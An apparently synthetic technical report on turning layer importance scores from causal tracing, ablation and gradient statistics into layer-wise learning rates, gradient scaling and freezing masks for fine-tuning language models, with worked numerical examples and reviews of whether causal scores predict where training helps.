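# Turning layer importance scores into layer-wise learning rates, gradient scaling and freezing masks

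## Layers, causal tracing and the training settings that can differ by layer

A neural network passes an input through a stack of layers to produce an output, and training improves the output by adjusting each layer's weights. Most training runs use the same learning rate, which controls how far weights move at each step, for every layer. Layer-wise training gives some layers larger steps than others or freezes some layers, so it needs a way to distinguish between them. One way is to give each layer $l$ an importance score $s_l$, which measures how much the layer matters to a task or behaviour. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, get these scores by interfering with a layer and measuring how the output changes, while optimisation researchers tend to get them from quantities that training already computes.

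### The transformer layer and the residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. Its layers revise these vectors in turn, and the model then uses the last vector to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, is a small two-step network that works on each token's vector separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the vector at token $i$ after layer $l$, the hidden state, as a sum:

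$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \text{attn}_i^{(l)} + \text{mlp}_i^{(l)}$$

The plus signs mean that each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this stream, and whatever it adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. This makes it easy to remove one layer's contribution, or to put it back, while the rest of the network runs as before. But the stream after layer 15 holds the contributions of every layer up to that point, so a measurement of it depends on more than layer 15's weights.

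### Fine-tuning and the update rules

Fine-tuning continues the training of a model that has already learned from a large general body of text, usually on a much smaller set of examples. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes full fine-tuning as starting every weight at its pretrained value and adjusting it to raise the log-probability of the desired text. The loss is the negative of this log-probability. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for all layers on a small batch of examples. Let $\theta_l$ be the weights of layer $l$ and $g_l$ the corresponding part of the gradient.

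Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights against the gradient. With momentum, it moves them against a running sum of recent gradients, which smooths out the noise from batch to batch. In the form that PyTorch, a widely used software library for training networks, documents, the update for one layer is

$$u_l \leftarrow \mu u_l + g_l, \qquad \theta_l \leftarrow \theta_l - \eta_l u_l$$

Here $\mu$ is the momentum factor, often 0.9. The layer's learning rate, $\eta_l = m_l \eta$, is the base rate $\eta$ times the layer's multiplier $m_l$, which is 1 for every layer in ordinary training. If the gradient stays constant and $\mu$ is 0.9, $u_l$ settles at ten times the gradient, so momentum also lengthens the steps.

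Changing a layer's learning rate in the middle of a run has different effects depending on how this rule is implemented. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) multiplies each gradient by the learning rate before adding it to the running sum, while PyTorch multiplies the whole sum afterwards. The two versions agree at a constant rate, but when the rate changes, only PyTorch's version applies the new rate to old gradients.

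Language models mostly train with AdamW instead, a variant of the Adam optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. It keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. With all operations taken weight by weight, step $t$ for layer $l$ is

$$u_l \leftarrow \beta_1 u_l + (1-\beta_1)\, g_l, \qquad v_l \leftarrow \beta_2 v_l + (1-\beta_2)\, g_l^2$$

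$$\hat u_l = \frac{u_l}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_l = \frac{v_l}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$$\theta_l \leftarrow \theta_l - \eta_l \lambda \theta_l - \eta_l \frac{\hat u_l}{\sqrt{\hat v_l} + \epsilon}$$

(Kingma and Ba write the first average as $m$; this report uses $u$ because $m_l$ is the multiplier.) The average $u_l$ acts as momentum. The average $v_l$ is the second-moment estimate, and its square root tracks the typical size of each weight's gradient. Both start at zero, so they are too small at first. With the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the first average after one step is only a tenth of the gradient, and dividing by $1 - 0.9$ corrects this. The constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. It has little other effect unless a layer's gradients are tiny, when it shortens the steps. The last term divides an average gradient by a typical gradient size, so the learning rate roughly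 caps how far any weight moves in one step, as Kingma and Ba find.

The term $\eta_l \lambda \theta_l$ is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to keep weights from growing large. The older approach added $\lambda\theta_l$ to the gradient. Adam then divides the decay by $\sqrt{\hat v_l}$ along with the gradient, so weights with large gradients decay less. Loshchilov and Hutter took the decay out of the gradient and subtracted it separately. This is the "decoupled" weight decay that the W in AdamW stands for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical $\lambda$ for language models.

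PyTorch decouples weight decay from the learning rate less completely than the original paper does. Loshchilov and Hutter multiply the decay by a schedule factor but not by the base learning rate. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, the decay is $\eta_l\lambda\theta_l$, as written above, so a layer with twice the learning rate also decays twice as fast. At PyTorch's defaults, a learning rate of 0.001 and a $\lambda$ of 0.01, decay alone removes about 1% of a weight over 1,000 steps. Doubling the layer's learning rate raises this to about 2%. The effect is small in a short run, but a scheme that varies the learning rate by layer and leaves $\lambda$ alone also varies the decay. In full fine-tuning, decay pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values, so it doesn't protect what the model learned earlier.

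### LoRA

Full fine-tuning needs a lot of memory, since AdamW stores two averages for every weight. Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, as a cheaper route. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices whose product adds a correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the correction. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. After training, one can add the correction to $W_0$, so running the model takes no extra computation. A square matrix at GPT-3's width of 12,288 holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-4 LoRA correction to it holds about 98,000. For GPT-3 as a whole, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350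 gigabytes.

They trained corrections only for the attention matrices. More recent work often goes further, and *BaLoRA* (2026) describes LoRA as a pair of matrices in each linear layer. Either way, $\theta_l$ in the update rules now means the matrices $A$ and $B$ of layer $l$. Weight decay also has a different effect, because shrinking $A$ and $B$ shrinks the correction and draws the layer back towards its pretrained state.

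### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, also called activation patching, to find where a language model stores facts. It has become a standard way of scoring parts of a network by intervening on them. The method compares three runs of the same model on the same prompt.

1. In the clean run, the model receives a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The experimenter records every hidden state, along with the probability $P[o]$ of the right answer $o$, "Seattle".
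2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" drops to $P_*[o]$.
3. In the corrupted run with restoration, the noise stays, but at one token $i$ and one layer $l$ the experimenter overwrites the hidden state with its value from the clean run. All later computation proceeds from there without interference.

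The indirect effect of that hidden state is the probability of the right answer that the restoration recovers:

$$\text{IE}_i^{(l)} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

A state with a large indirect effect carries information that the answer depends on. Causal tracing involves no training, and all three runs use the same weights, so it does not establish whether a high indirect effect marks a good place to train.

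Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, completes correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the run corrupted with noise. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the drop. Effects were also high in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, but this is close to automatic because the model computes its prediction from the final vector there, so restoring that vector restores the prediction. Anyone who condenses a trace into one number per layer has to choose which tokens to count, and counting the last token of the prompt will make the late layers look important whatever the task.

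A layer's hidden state also includes what earlier layers added to the residual stream, so restoring it does not isolate that layer's own contribution. To do so, Meng and colleagues also restored attention and MLP outputs separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, the MLPs then recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. This is fair evidence that the middle MLPs matter for recalling facts, but it applies to a group of layers and cannot rank the layers within it. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by searching for sets of components that work together.

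Causal tracing results also depend on the type of corruption. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) swapped subjects instead of adding noise, for instance "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", and restored windows of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL. The clear peak that noise produces around layer 16 was no longer prominent. Across window sizes, the noise peaks were two to five times as high as the swap peaks. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that don't occur in normal use, and they recommend the swap. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) recomputed the average effects and found a less stable pattern than Meng and colleagues had reported. A causal trace is still a real measurement, but a layer-wise scheme would use the height of its peaks, which varies with how the input was corrupted.

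Other scores come from removing a component instead of restoring it, as in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026), or from the gradient.

### Four settings, and a direction

Given a score for each layer, there are four settings in the update rules that it could change:

- The learning rate. Each layer gets its own multiplier $m_l$. PyTorch's *torch.optim* documentation shows how to do this with parameter groups, which are lists of weights with their own options; its example trains the body of a network at a rate of 0.01 and the final classifier at 0.001.
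- The gradient scale. The training code multiplies $g_l$ by a factor before the optimiser receives it. In AdamW the factor enters both running averages, so this is not just another way of setting the learning rate.
- Whether the layer trains at all. A freezing mask assigns 1 to layers that train and 0 to layers that stay fixed. Hu and colleagues include a GPT-2 baseline that trains only the last two layers, and *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) uses a score to choose the half of the layers that receive LoRA matrices.
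- The probability of being trained. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LISA*, draw a few middle layers at random, train them for a fixed number of steps while the other middle layers stay frozen, and then draw again.

In PyTorch's AdamW, a learning-rate multiplier of zero stops both the gradient step and the weight decay, so the layer's weights stay fixed, as they would under a freezing mask. Freezing the layer outright also saves the memory for its gradients and running averages.

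A scheme needs a direction as well as a setting, because an importance score does not determine whether to train a layer more or less. If layer 4 matters most to some behaviour, someone might train it hardest to change that behaviour, or freeze it first to preserve the behaviour while teaching the model something else. Past correlations are not a safe guide to the direction either. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) reports that two layer metrics, one of them the gradient norm, tracked the benefit of LoRA on three models. On a fourth, Qwen-7B, they pointed to layers 8 to 11, which were the worst group of layers to train.

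### A six-layer example

It helps to have one small set of numbers on which to compare schemes. Take an imaginary model with six layers, counted from the input, and suppose that tracing some behaviour gives average indirect effects of 1, 2, 6, 7, 3 and 1 percentage points. Dividing each by their sum, 20, gives scores that add up to 1:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
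| Score $s_l$ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The peak in the middle layers loosely follows causal traces of factual recall, though real models have many more layers and less tidy scores. If all six layers mattered equally, each would score about 0.167. Layers 3 and 4 are well above that level and together hold 0.65 of the total, while layer 5 is just below it. The highest score is seven times the lowest, which layers 1 and 6 share.

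## Computing an importance score for each layer

The scores in the six-layer example came from causal tracing, but several other measurements also give one number per layer, and they can rank the same layers differently. These include other causal scores; gradient scores, which estimate how the loss would respond to small changes in a layer's weights; and scores that take less compute and only compare the vectors entering and leaving a layer. Below, $L$ is the number of layers and $N$ is the number of calibration prompts, the examples used to compute the score.

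### Causal scores

Causal tracing was designed for one-word answers such as "Seattle", but maths and code need longer ones. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, therefore sum the effects over the answer's tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, average over prompts, and normalise across layers:

$$\text{AIE}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_t^{(l)}}[y_t] - P_*[y_t]\Big), \qquad s_l = \frac{\text{AIE}^{(l)}}{\sum_k \text{AIE}^{(k)}}$$

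They add noise to randomly chosen tokens, since a maths problem has no single subject to corrupt. The result measures each layer's share of the recoverable information about the answer. Long answers count for more unless you divide by the answer length $T$. The restored state must be at or before the position from which the model predicts $y_t$, because later positions cannot affect that prediction. If it is at exactly that position, the last layers score highly almost automatically, as they did for Meng and colleagues.

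Causal tracing takes a lot of compute. Each prompt needs a clean run, a corrupted run and one restored run per token and layer, so a 200-token answer in a 32-layer model takes 6,400 restored runs. Averaging over noise samples multiplies that by the number of samples, and *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) used ten.

Zero-ablation avoids the corrupted prompt. It sets a layer's attention output $a_l$ to zero in one run and its MLP output $m_l$ to zero in another, then adds the two changes in the prediction. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* gives the score as

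$$s_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\Big(\big|p(t^*|x) - p_{a_l = 0}(t^*|x)\big| + \big|p(t^*|x) - p_{m_l = 0}(t^*|x)\big|\Big)$$

Here $m_l$ is the MLP output, not the multiplier. The method needs no labels because the token $t^*$ is the model's own top prediction. It takes $2L + 1$ forward passes per prompt, or 1,710 for 30 prompts in a 28-layer model. For a small model on one GPU, this takes under a minute.

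The score measures how much the current next-token prediction depends on the layer, including dependence that isn't specific to the task. For example, removing GPT-2's first MLP disturbs almost any prediction. Taking absolute values also hides the direction of the effect, so a layer that made the right answer less likely scores as high as one that made it equally more likely. Finally, later layers never receive a zero output in normal use, which is why Zhang and Nanda extend their concern about noise to ablations.

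With a base model and a tuned version of it, one can also copy activations from one to the other. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, did this to find where preference tuning takes effect. Each example has a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that people preferred and a response $y^-$ that they rejected. The score is the change in the base model's preference margin when it receives the tuned model's hidden states at layer $l$:

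$$\Delta = \log p(y^+|x) - \log p(y^-|x), \qquad s_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \big(\Delta_{\text{base, tuned } h^{(l)}} - \Delta_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The effect was largest in the middle layers when measured on 80 preference pairs with Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. Chaudhury then used LASSO, a regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero, to predict the effect from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 of the 16 had a nonzero coefficient.

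I don't think this is good evidence that alignment sits in layer 8. The coefficient is −0.18, so a larger distance at that layer went with a smaller gain. LASSO also tends to keep one predictor from a correlated group, and neighbouring layers' activations are strongly correlated. Because hidden states accumulate over depth, patching the last layer at every token should reproduce nearly the whole difference between the models. A patching score that peaks in the middle layers and then falls may therefore partly reflect a mismatch between tuned lower layers and untuned upper ones.

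### Corruption, metric and window

Zhang and Nanda's comparison of patching methods is the best guide to the choices that change a causal score. Part of their case against using noise comes from sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where GPT-2 small should answer "Mary". Some of its attention heads copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". Swapping names reversed the two names' roles but kept this behaviour. With noise, the heads put 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that control these copying heads then recovered the answer fully after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

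A swap needs a second prompt with the same number of tokens and a comparable meaning, so noise is the fallback when none exists. The results also depend on which tokens one corrupts. Changing the second "John" missed most of the name-copying heads, while changing the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three. For a layer-wise training scheme, it makes sense to corrupt the information that fine-tuning is meant to change.

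The output metric can also change the ranking. Probability cannot fall below zero, so if corruption has already pushed the right answer close to zero, a layer that hurts the answer looks neutral. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, where a logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. With $r$ the right answer and $r'$ the answer to the swapped prompt,

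$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(r) - \text{logit}(r'), \qquad \text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{restored}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

This is 0 when restoration does nothing and 1 when it fully repairs the output, so it also puts prompts on a common scale. In their test of factual recall with swapped subjects, the last subject token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, but 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. A layer score that counts only the last subject token therefore leaves out much more of the effect under the logit difference than under probability. When there is no single wrong answer to compare with, KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, is a reasonable substitute for the logit difference.

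Traces also differ in how many adjacent layers they restore at once. Meng and colleagues used ten, while *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) uses five by default. A window of three centred on layer $l$ measures the information in layers $l-1$, $l$ and $l+1$ together, which blurs the scores. If the effects in the six-layer example (1, 2, 6, 7, 3 and 1) averaged over windows of three, the highest score would be 3.6 times the lowest instead of seven times.

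In GPT-2 XL, however, Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several layers at once had a higher peak effect than adding up the layers' separate effects. It was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or a window may block corrupted information that would get past a single restored layer. Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first and attributing a window's effect to the whole window. A scheme that sets a different learning rate for each layer should follow that advice or give every layer in a window the same rate.

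### Gradient scores

These scores don't require intervening on each layer in turn, since a single backward pass covers every layer. Most of them combine two quantities. For weight $j$, these are the mean gradient over examples, $\mu_j$, which is the part the examples share, and the variance $\sigma_j^2$, which measures how much the gradient differs from one example to the next.

The simplest score is the mean gradient norm per parameter. Tian, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *GRASS*, average it over $K$ batches:

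$$s_l = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sqrt{\frac{\|g_{l,k}\|_2^2}{d_l}}$$

Here $g_{l,k}$ is the layer's gradient on batch $k$, $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $d_l$ is the number of weights in the layer. The score is the typical size of a gradient entry. It relates to training because a small plain SGD step at rate $\eta$ lowers the loss by about $\eta\|g_l\|_2^2$. Averaging within a batch cancels most of the disagreement between examples' gradients, so with large batches the score mainly reflects $\mu_j$. Tian and colleagues collect the score over 150 batches before training starts, and they say it isn't a causal measure.

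The relative gradient norm divides by the size of the weights instead:

$$s_l = \frac{\|g_l\|_2}{\|\theta_l\|_2}$$

The ratio of a layer's gradient norm to its weight norm, multiplied by the learning rate, is the fraction by which one plain SGD step would change the layer. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) introduced this ratio as a criterion for selecting layers in vision networks. *Adaptive transfer learning for surgical tool presence detection in laparoscopic videos* (2025), also on vision, explains that raw gradient norms depend on the scale of a layer's weights, so they are hard to compare between layers whose weights differ in scale.

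Neither score works on LoRA matrices at the first step. $B$ starts at zero, so its weight norm is zero and the ratio is undefined. The gradient of $A$ is also zero, because changing $A$ has no effect while $B$ is zero. One can measure the gradient of the frozen matrix $W_0$ instead, or wait until both matrices have changed.

The gradient signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how far examples agree about the direction in which a layer should move. *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (2024) gives an estimate that uses the small batches, or microbatches, that many training runs already process one after another before each update. With $A$ microbatches of $M$ examples, microbatch gradients $g_m$ and their average $g$, all for one layer,

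$$P_N = \frac{AM}{A-1}\sum_j\Big(\frac{1}{A}\sum_m g_{m,j}^2 - g_j^2\Big), \qquad P_S = \sum_j g_j^2 - \frac{P_N}{AM}, \qquad s_l = \frac{P_S}{P_N}$$

$P_N$ estimates the sum of $\sigma_j^2$ over the layer, and $P_S$ estimates the sum of $\mu_j^2$. The subtraction in $P_S$ removes the noise that remains in the averaged gradient. With few microbatches, $P_S$ can be negative, which means the signal is too weak to measure.

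Papers also use the name SNR for other quantities. *Surgical Fine-Tuning* describes SNR as a comparison across inputs, but its printed formula takes the mean and variance over the entries of each input's gradient, then averages over inputs. If a layer has two weights whose gradients are +5 and −5 on every input, this formula gives zero even though the gradients are identical across inputs. *No More Adam* (2024) also measures variance between the parameters of a block. *MoLS* (2026) defines the ratio for each weight as $\mu_j^2/\sigma_j^2$ and shows that Adam already shrinks the average step where this ratio is low, so scaling by SNR on top of Adam partly repeats that correction.

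Fisher information measures how strongly small weight changes alter the model's output distribution. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, compute a layer-wise version from examples $x_i$ with known answers $y_i$:

$$s_l = \frac{1}{N d_l}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j \in l}\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y_i|x_i)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2$$

This score is the empirical Fisher. Because the answers are fixed rather than sampled from the model, it measures the sensitivity of those answers' log-probability, not of the model's output distribution. Each example's gradient is squared before averaging, so weight $j$ contributes $\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2$, the squared mean plus the variance of its gradient across examples. Examples whose gradients have opposite signs therefore both add to the score. This requires a separate gradient for each example. Squaring the batch gradient is faster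 but gives a different quantity.

The choice of score can change which layer ranks first. Suppose layers P and Q have one weight each, and two examples give gradients of +3 and −1 in P, and +2 and +2 in Q. The average gradient is 1 in P and 2 in Q, so Q ranks first by gradient norm. The Fisher score is 5 in P and 4 in Q, so P ranks first by that measure. The SNR is 0.25 in P and infinite in Q, which puts Q first again. Q is the better choice for fast, consistent progress on the task, but a careless change to P does more damage to individual answers.

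All of these scores are local. *IGU-LoRA* (2026) points out that plain gradients give near-zero importance in saturated regions, where small changes barely affect the output. A layer can be essential to a behaviour and still have a tiny gradient because the model already performs the behaviour well.

### Scores without labels or gradients

Pang and colleagues use their Fisher scores mainly to justify something cheaper. They compare the vector that enters a layer with the one that leaves it, at the last token of each prompt:

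$$c_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\langle h_n^{(l-1)}, h_n^{(l)}\rangle}{\|h_n^{(l-1)}\|_2\,\|h_n^{(l)}\|_2}, \qquad s_l = 1 - c_l$$

The cosine similarity $c_l$ is 1 if the layer leaves the vector's direction unchanged, so a lower $c_l$ means the layer is more important. Scoring every layer takes one forward pass per prompt, and 100 prompts took 2.8 seconds on Llama-3.2-3B.

Across four models and two tasks, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and Fisher score ranged from −0.76 to −0.91. Much of this strong correlation may come from a shared pattern over depth, since Fisher scores tend to be high in the early layers and rise again at the end. Pang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the Fisher score is at least $A_l(1 - c_l)$. But $A_l$ varies by layer, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the two scores rank layers alike. Cosine similarity also measures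 how much a layer changes the vector, whether or not the change matters for the task.

### Scores from a trial run

Other scores require some training first. A learned mask attaches an adjustable gate to each layer, trains the gates along with the task, and uses the final gate values as importance scores. Weight growth compares how large each layer's weights or updates become during an ordinary LoRA run. Pan and colleagues found that these sizes were very uneven across layers, which led them to develop LISA. Another score comes from removing a trained adapter one layer at a time and measuring the KL divergence from the intact adapter's output. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) found the largest effects in middle-to-late layers this way. These scores show where one run made its changes, which might have been elsewhere with a different learning rate or adapter size.

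The table gives the cost of each score for $N$ prompts and $L$ layers.

| Score | Question answered | Passes needed | Typical misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect | Where can clean information repair the answer? | $N(L+2)$ forward for one token position; $N(TL+2)$ for $T$ positions | Treating a window's effect as one layer's |
| Zero-ablation | Which layers does the current prediction depend on? | $N(2L+1)$ forward | Reading general disruption as task importance |
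| Base-to-tuned patching | At what depth do tuned activations change behaviour? | $2N(L+2)$ forward for $N$ response pairs | Ignoring what earlier layers contributed |
| Mean gradient norm | Where would a small step lower the loss most, per weight? | Forward and backward on $K$ batches | Reading a small gradient as an unimportant layer |
| Relative gradient norm | Which layers would change most relative to their size? | Forward and backward on one or more batches | Applying it to weights that start at zero |
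| Gradient SNR | Where do examples agree on the update? | Forward and backward on several microbatches | Mixing up its definitions |
| Empirical Fisher | Where are the given answers most sensitive to weight changes? | $N$ forward and backward, one example at a time | Squaring the batch gradient |
| Cosine similarity | Which layers turn the hidden vector most? | $N$ forward | Forgetting that low similarity means high importance |
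| Weight growth or learned mask | Where did a trial run put its changes or open its gates? | A training run | Assuming another run would do the same |

### Making scores comparable

Layer size affects any score that sums over weights. Most language models repeat layers of the same shape, so dividing by $d_l$ doesn't change how those layers rank, but it greatly affects the scores of parts outside the stack. An input embedding table can hold hundreds of millions of weights, yet a batch gives gradients only to the rows for tokens it contains, so a per-weight average makes the table look unimportant. (If the model shares this table with its output head, the other rows get gradients too.) Normalisation weights, which rescale the hidden vector inside each layer, are few and usually start near 1, so their relative gradient norms aren't comparable with those of large matrices. It is safer to compute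 $s_l$ from the attention and MLP matrices alone, and to choose settings for the embeddings, output head and normalisation weights separately.

Dividing by the total also fails when some effects are negative. Effects of 5, 3 and −2 sum to 6, which gives "shares" of 0.83, 0.50 and −0.33. Setting negative effects to zero fixes the arithmetic but hides which layers were harmful, so the raw values are worth keeping. Even after normalisation, a share of indirect effect and a share of Fisher information have no common unit, so only rankings can be compared across families of scores.

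The number of prompts needed depends on the score. For cosine similarity on Llama-3.2-3B, Pang and colleagues found that the ranking from a single prompt had a correlation of 0.938 with the ranking from 1,000, and ten prompts raised this to 0.990. This stability suggests that the score may depend more on the model than on the task. One way to check is to compute the score on unrelated text. If the ranking barely changes, the score depends little on the task.

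Zero-ablation is noisier. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* repeated the calibration five times on a 36-layer model, choosing the top ten layers each time. Two selections typically shared about seven layers with 10 prompts per draw and about eight with 30 or 100, compared with about three expected by chance. So the method finds a real set of high-scoring layers, but a couple of the top ten depend on which prompts are drawn. Repeating the draw a few times shows which layers those are, and a scheme shouldn't treat them very differently from layers with similar scores.

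## Checking whether causal importance shows where training helps

A causal score measures how much the current model relies on a layer. Setting learning rates instead requires knowing how much the model would improve if that layer changed. Some experiments find that layers with high causal scores are good places to train, but more find little or no connection.

### A two-weight example

Take a model with two weights, $f = a x_1 + b x_2$, whose inputs are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1. The weights are currently $a = 3$ and $b = 0$, and the correct values are $a = 3$ and $b = 1$. The average squared error is

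$$\mathcal{L}(a, b) = (a - 3)^2 + (b - 1)^2$$

which is currently 1. Setting $a$ to zero raises it to 10. Setting $b$ to zero has no effect, because $b$ is already zero, so an ablation score gives all the importance to $a$. But the gradient is 0 for $a$ and −2 for $b$, so only $b$ needs training. If each weight's multiplier were proportional to its ablation score, $b$ would never move and the error would stay at 1. Training $a$ faster would even do some harm. On a single example its gradient is $-2x_1x_2$, which averages to zero but usually isn't zero, so noisy steps would push $a$ away from its correct value.

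The size of the ablation effect doesn't depend on what the model still has to learn. If the correct values were $a = 5$ and $b = 0$, only $a$ would need training, yet removing $a$ would change the output by as much as before. Deep networks are less clear-cut, because layers feed into one another and a change in one can often replace a change in another. So it takes experiments to find out how much causal scores help in practice.

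### Editing facts

*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, by Hase and colleagues, tested whether causal tracing shows which layer to edit to change a fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly. They replaced each fact with a false one by editing a single MLP layer, at each of nine depths. Their main editing method was ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one MLP matrix. Meng and colleagues developed ROME alongside causal tracing.

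In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. The tracing effect at the edited layer alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13).

ROME is not a very demanding test, because its average success was above 96% at every depth except the last layer. The drop there probably accounts for much of the 94.7% and leaves little for tracing to explain. The fine-tuning results are more relevant to layer-wise training. Hase and colleagues also used Adam to fine-tune one layer or five adjacent ones, and tried other goals such as erasing or reinforcing a fact. Across all methods and goals, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added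 at most 3.2 percentage points. The clearest relationship appeared when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer to a noised prompt, the same input causal tracing uses.

Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact, but only some happen to do so. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what another has added. Their regression mainly shows that, once the layer is known, a fact's own trace adds little to the prediction of edit success. A layer-wise scheme would normally use scores averaged over many prompts, and the way those averages vary with depth could still be useful.

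Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, compared that average pattern with the results of training every possible set of layers. They could do this because their model had only six layers and 31 million weights. They trained it from scratch on artificial facts about 120,000 subjects, then fine-tuned each subset of layers to change either one fact or ten, training the MLPs, the attention or both.

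Activation patching pointed to the first layer's attention and to the first MLP at the subject's position. This matched the results for ROME, which worked best on the first layer, but not those for fine-tuning. Training the last layers changed the facts equally well and did less damage to the model's other knowledge. When changing ten facts, the runs that preserved the most accuracy trained the first MLP, the last MLP or the last attention layer, so patching would have identified only some of these layers. An experiment on a six-layer model with artificial data can't establish what happens in a large model, but it shows that the best layer depends on the method used to change the weights, even for the same model and facts.

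The type of causal score also matters. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) separates two stages of factual recall. Some MLPs look up a subject's attributes and add them to the residual stream, and later components extract the attribute needed to answer the prompt. The researchers argue that causal tracing favours the extraction stage because it measures effects on the final answer. To locate the lookup stage for facts about athletes, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the hidden states. They then chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly.

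They then fine-tuned each set of components to replace the athletes' sports, using three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The lookup layers and the components chosen by causal tracing had the same number of trainable weights. Training the components chosen by causal tracing worked no better than training the whole model. Edits to the lookup layers carried over to multiple-choice questions, where accuracy was more than 40% higher than with the other methods. The old facts were also harder to recover. After retraining on half of the original answers, the models recovered up to 63% of the other half when the edits had followed causal tracing, but only about 20% when the edits had been in the lookup layers. The advantage was much smaller when the task was to change the sport of every athlete in one sport, and most choices of layers then did about equally well. Localisation can therefore help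 training, but the successful version required a theory of what each stage does, not just a ranking by effect on the output.

### Repairing errors on noisy inputs

*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, by Labiosa and colleagues, moves from facts to reasoning. A model that can solve a maths problem may fail when the text contains typos, scanning errors or wrong words that sound alike. For each layer, they measured three things:

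- sensitivity, or how far the noisy input moves the hidden state from its clean value;
- patching recovery, the share of failed problems that the model solves once its clean hidden state at that layer is restored;
- repair, the change in accuracy on noisy problems after training a small LoRA adapter on five layers centred there.

On Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, the two models where patching worked reliably, sensitivity and patching recovery had strong rank correlations (−0.88 and −0.72), but neither measure involves training. Patching recovery and repair had correlations of +0.48 on Phi-3.5 and −0.64 on Llama-3, and both confidence intervals included zero. Neighbouring layers have similar scores, so the 32 layers of each model contain about as much information as three to five independent observations. That is too few to tell whether patching is a useful guide, a harmful one or neither.

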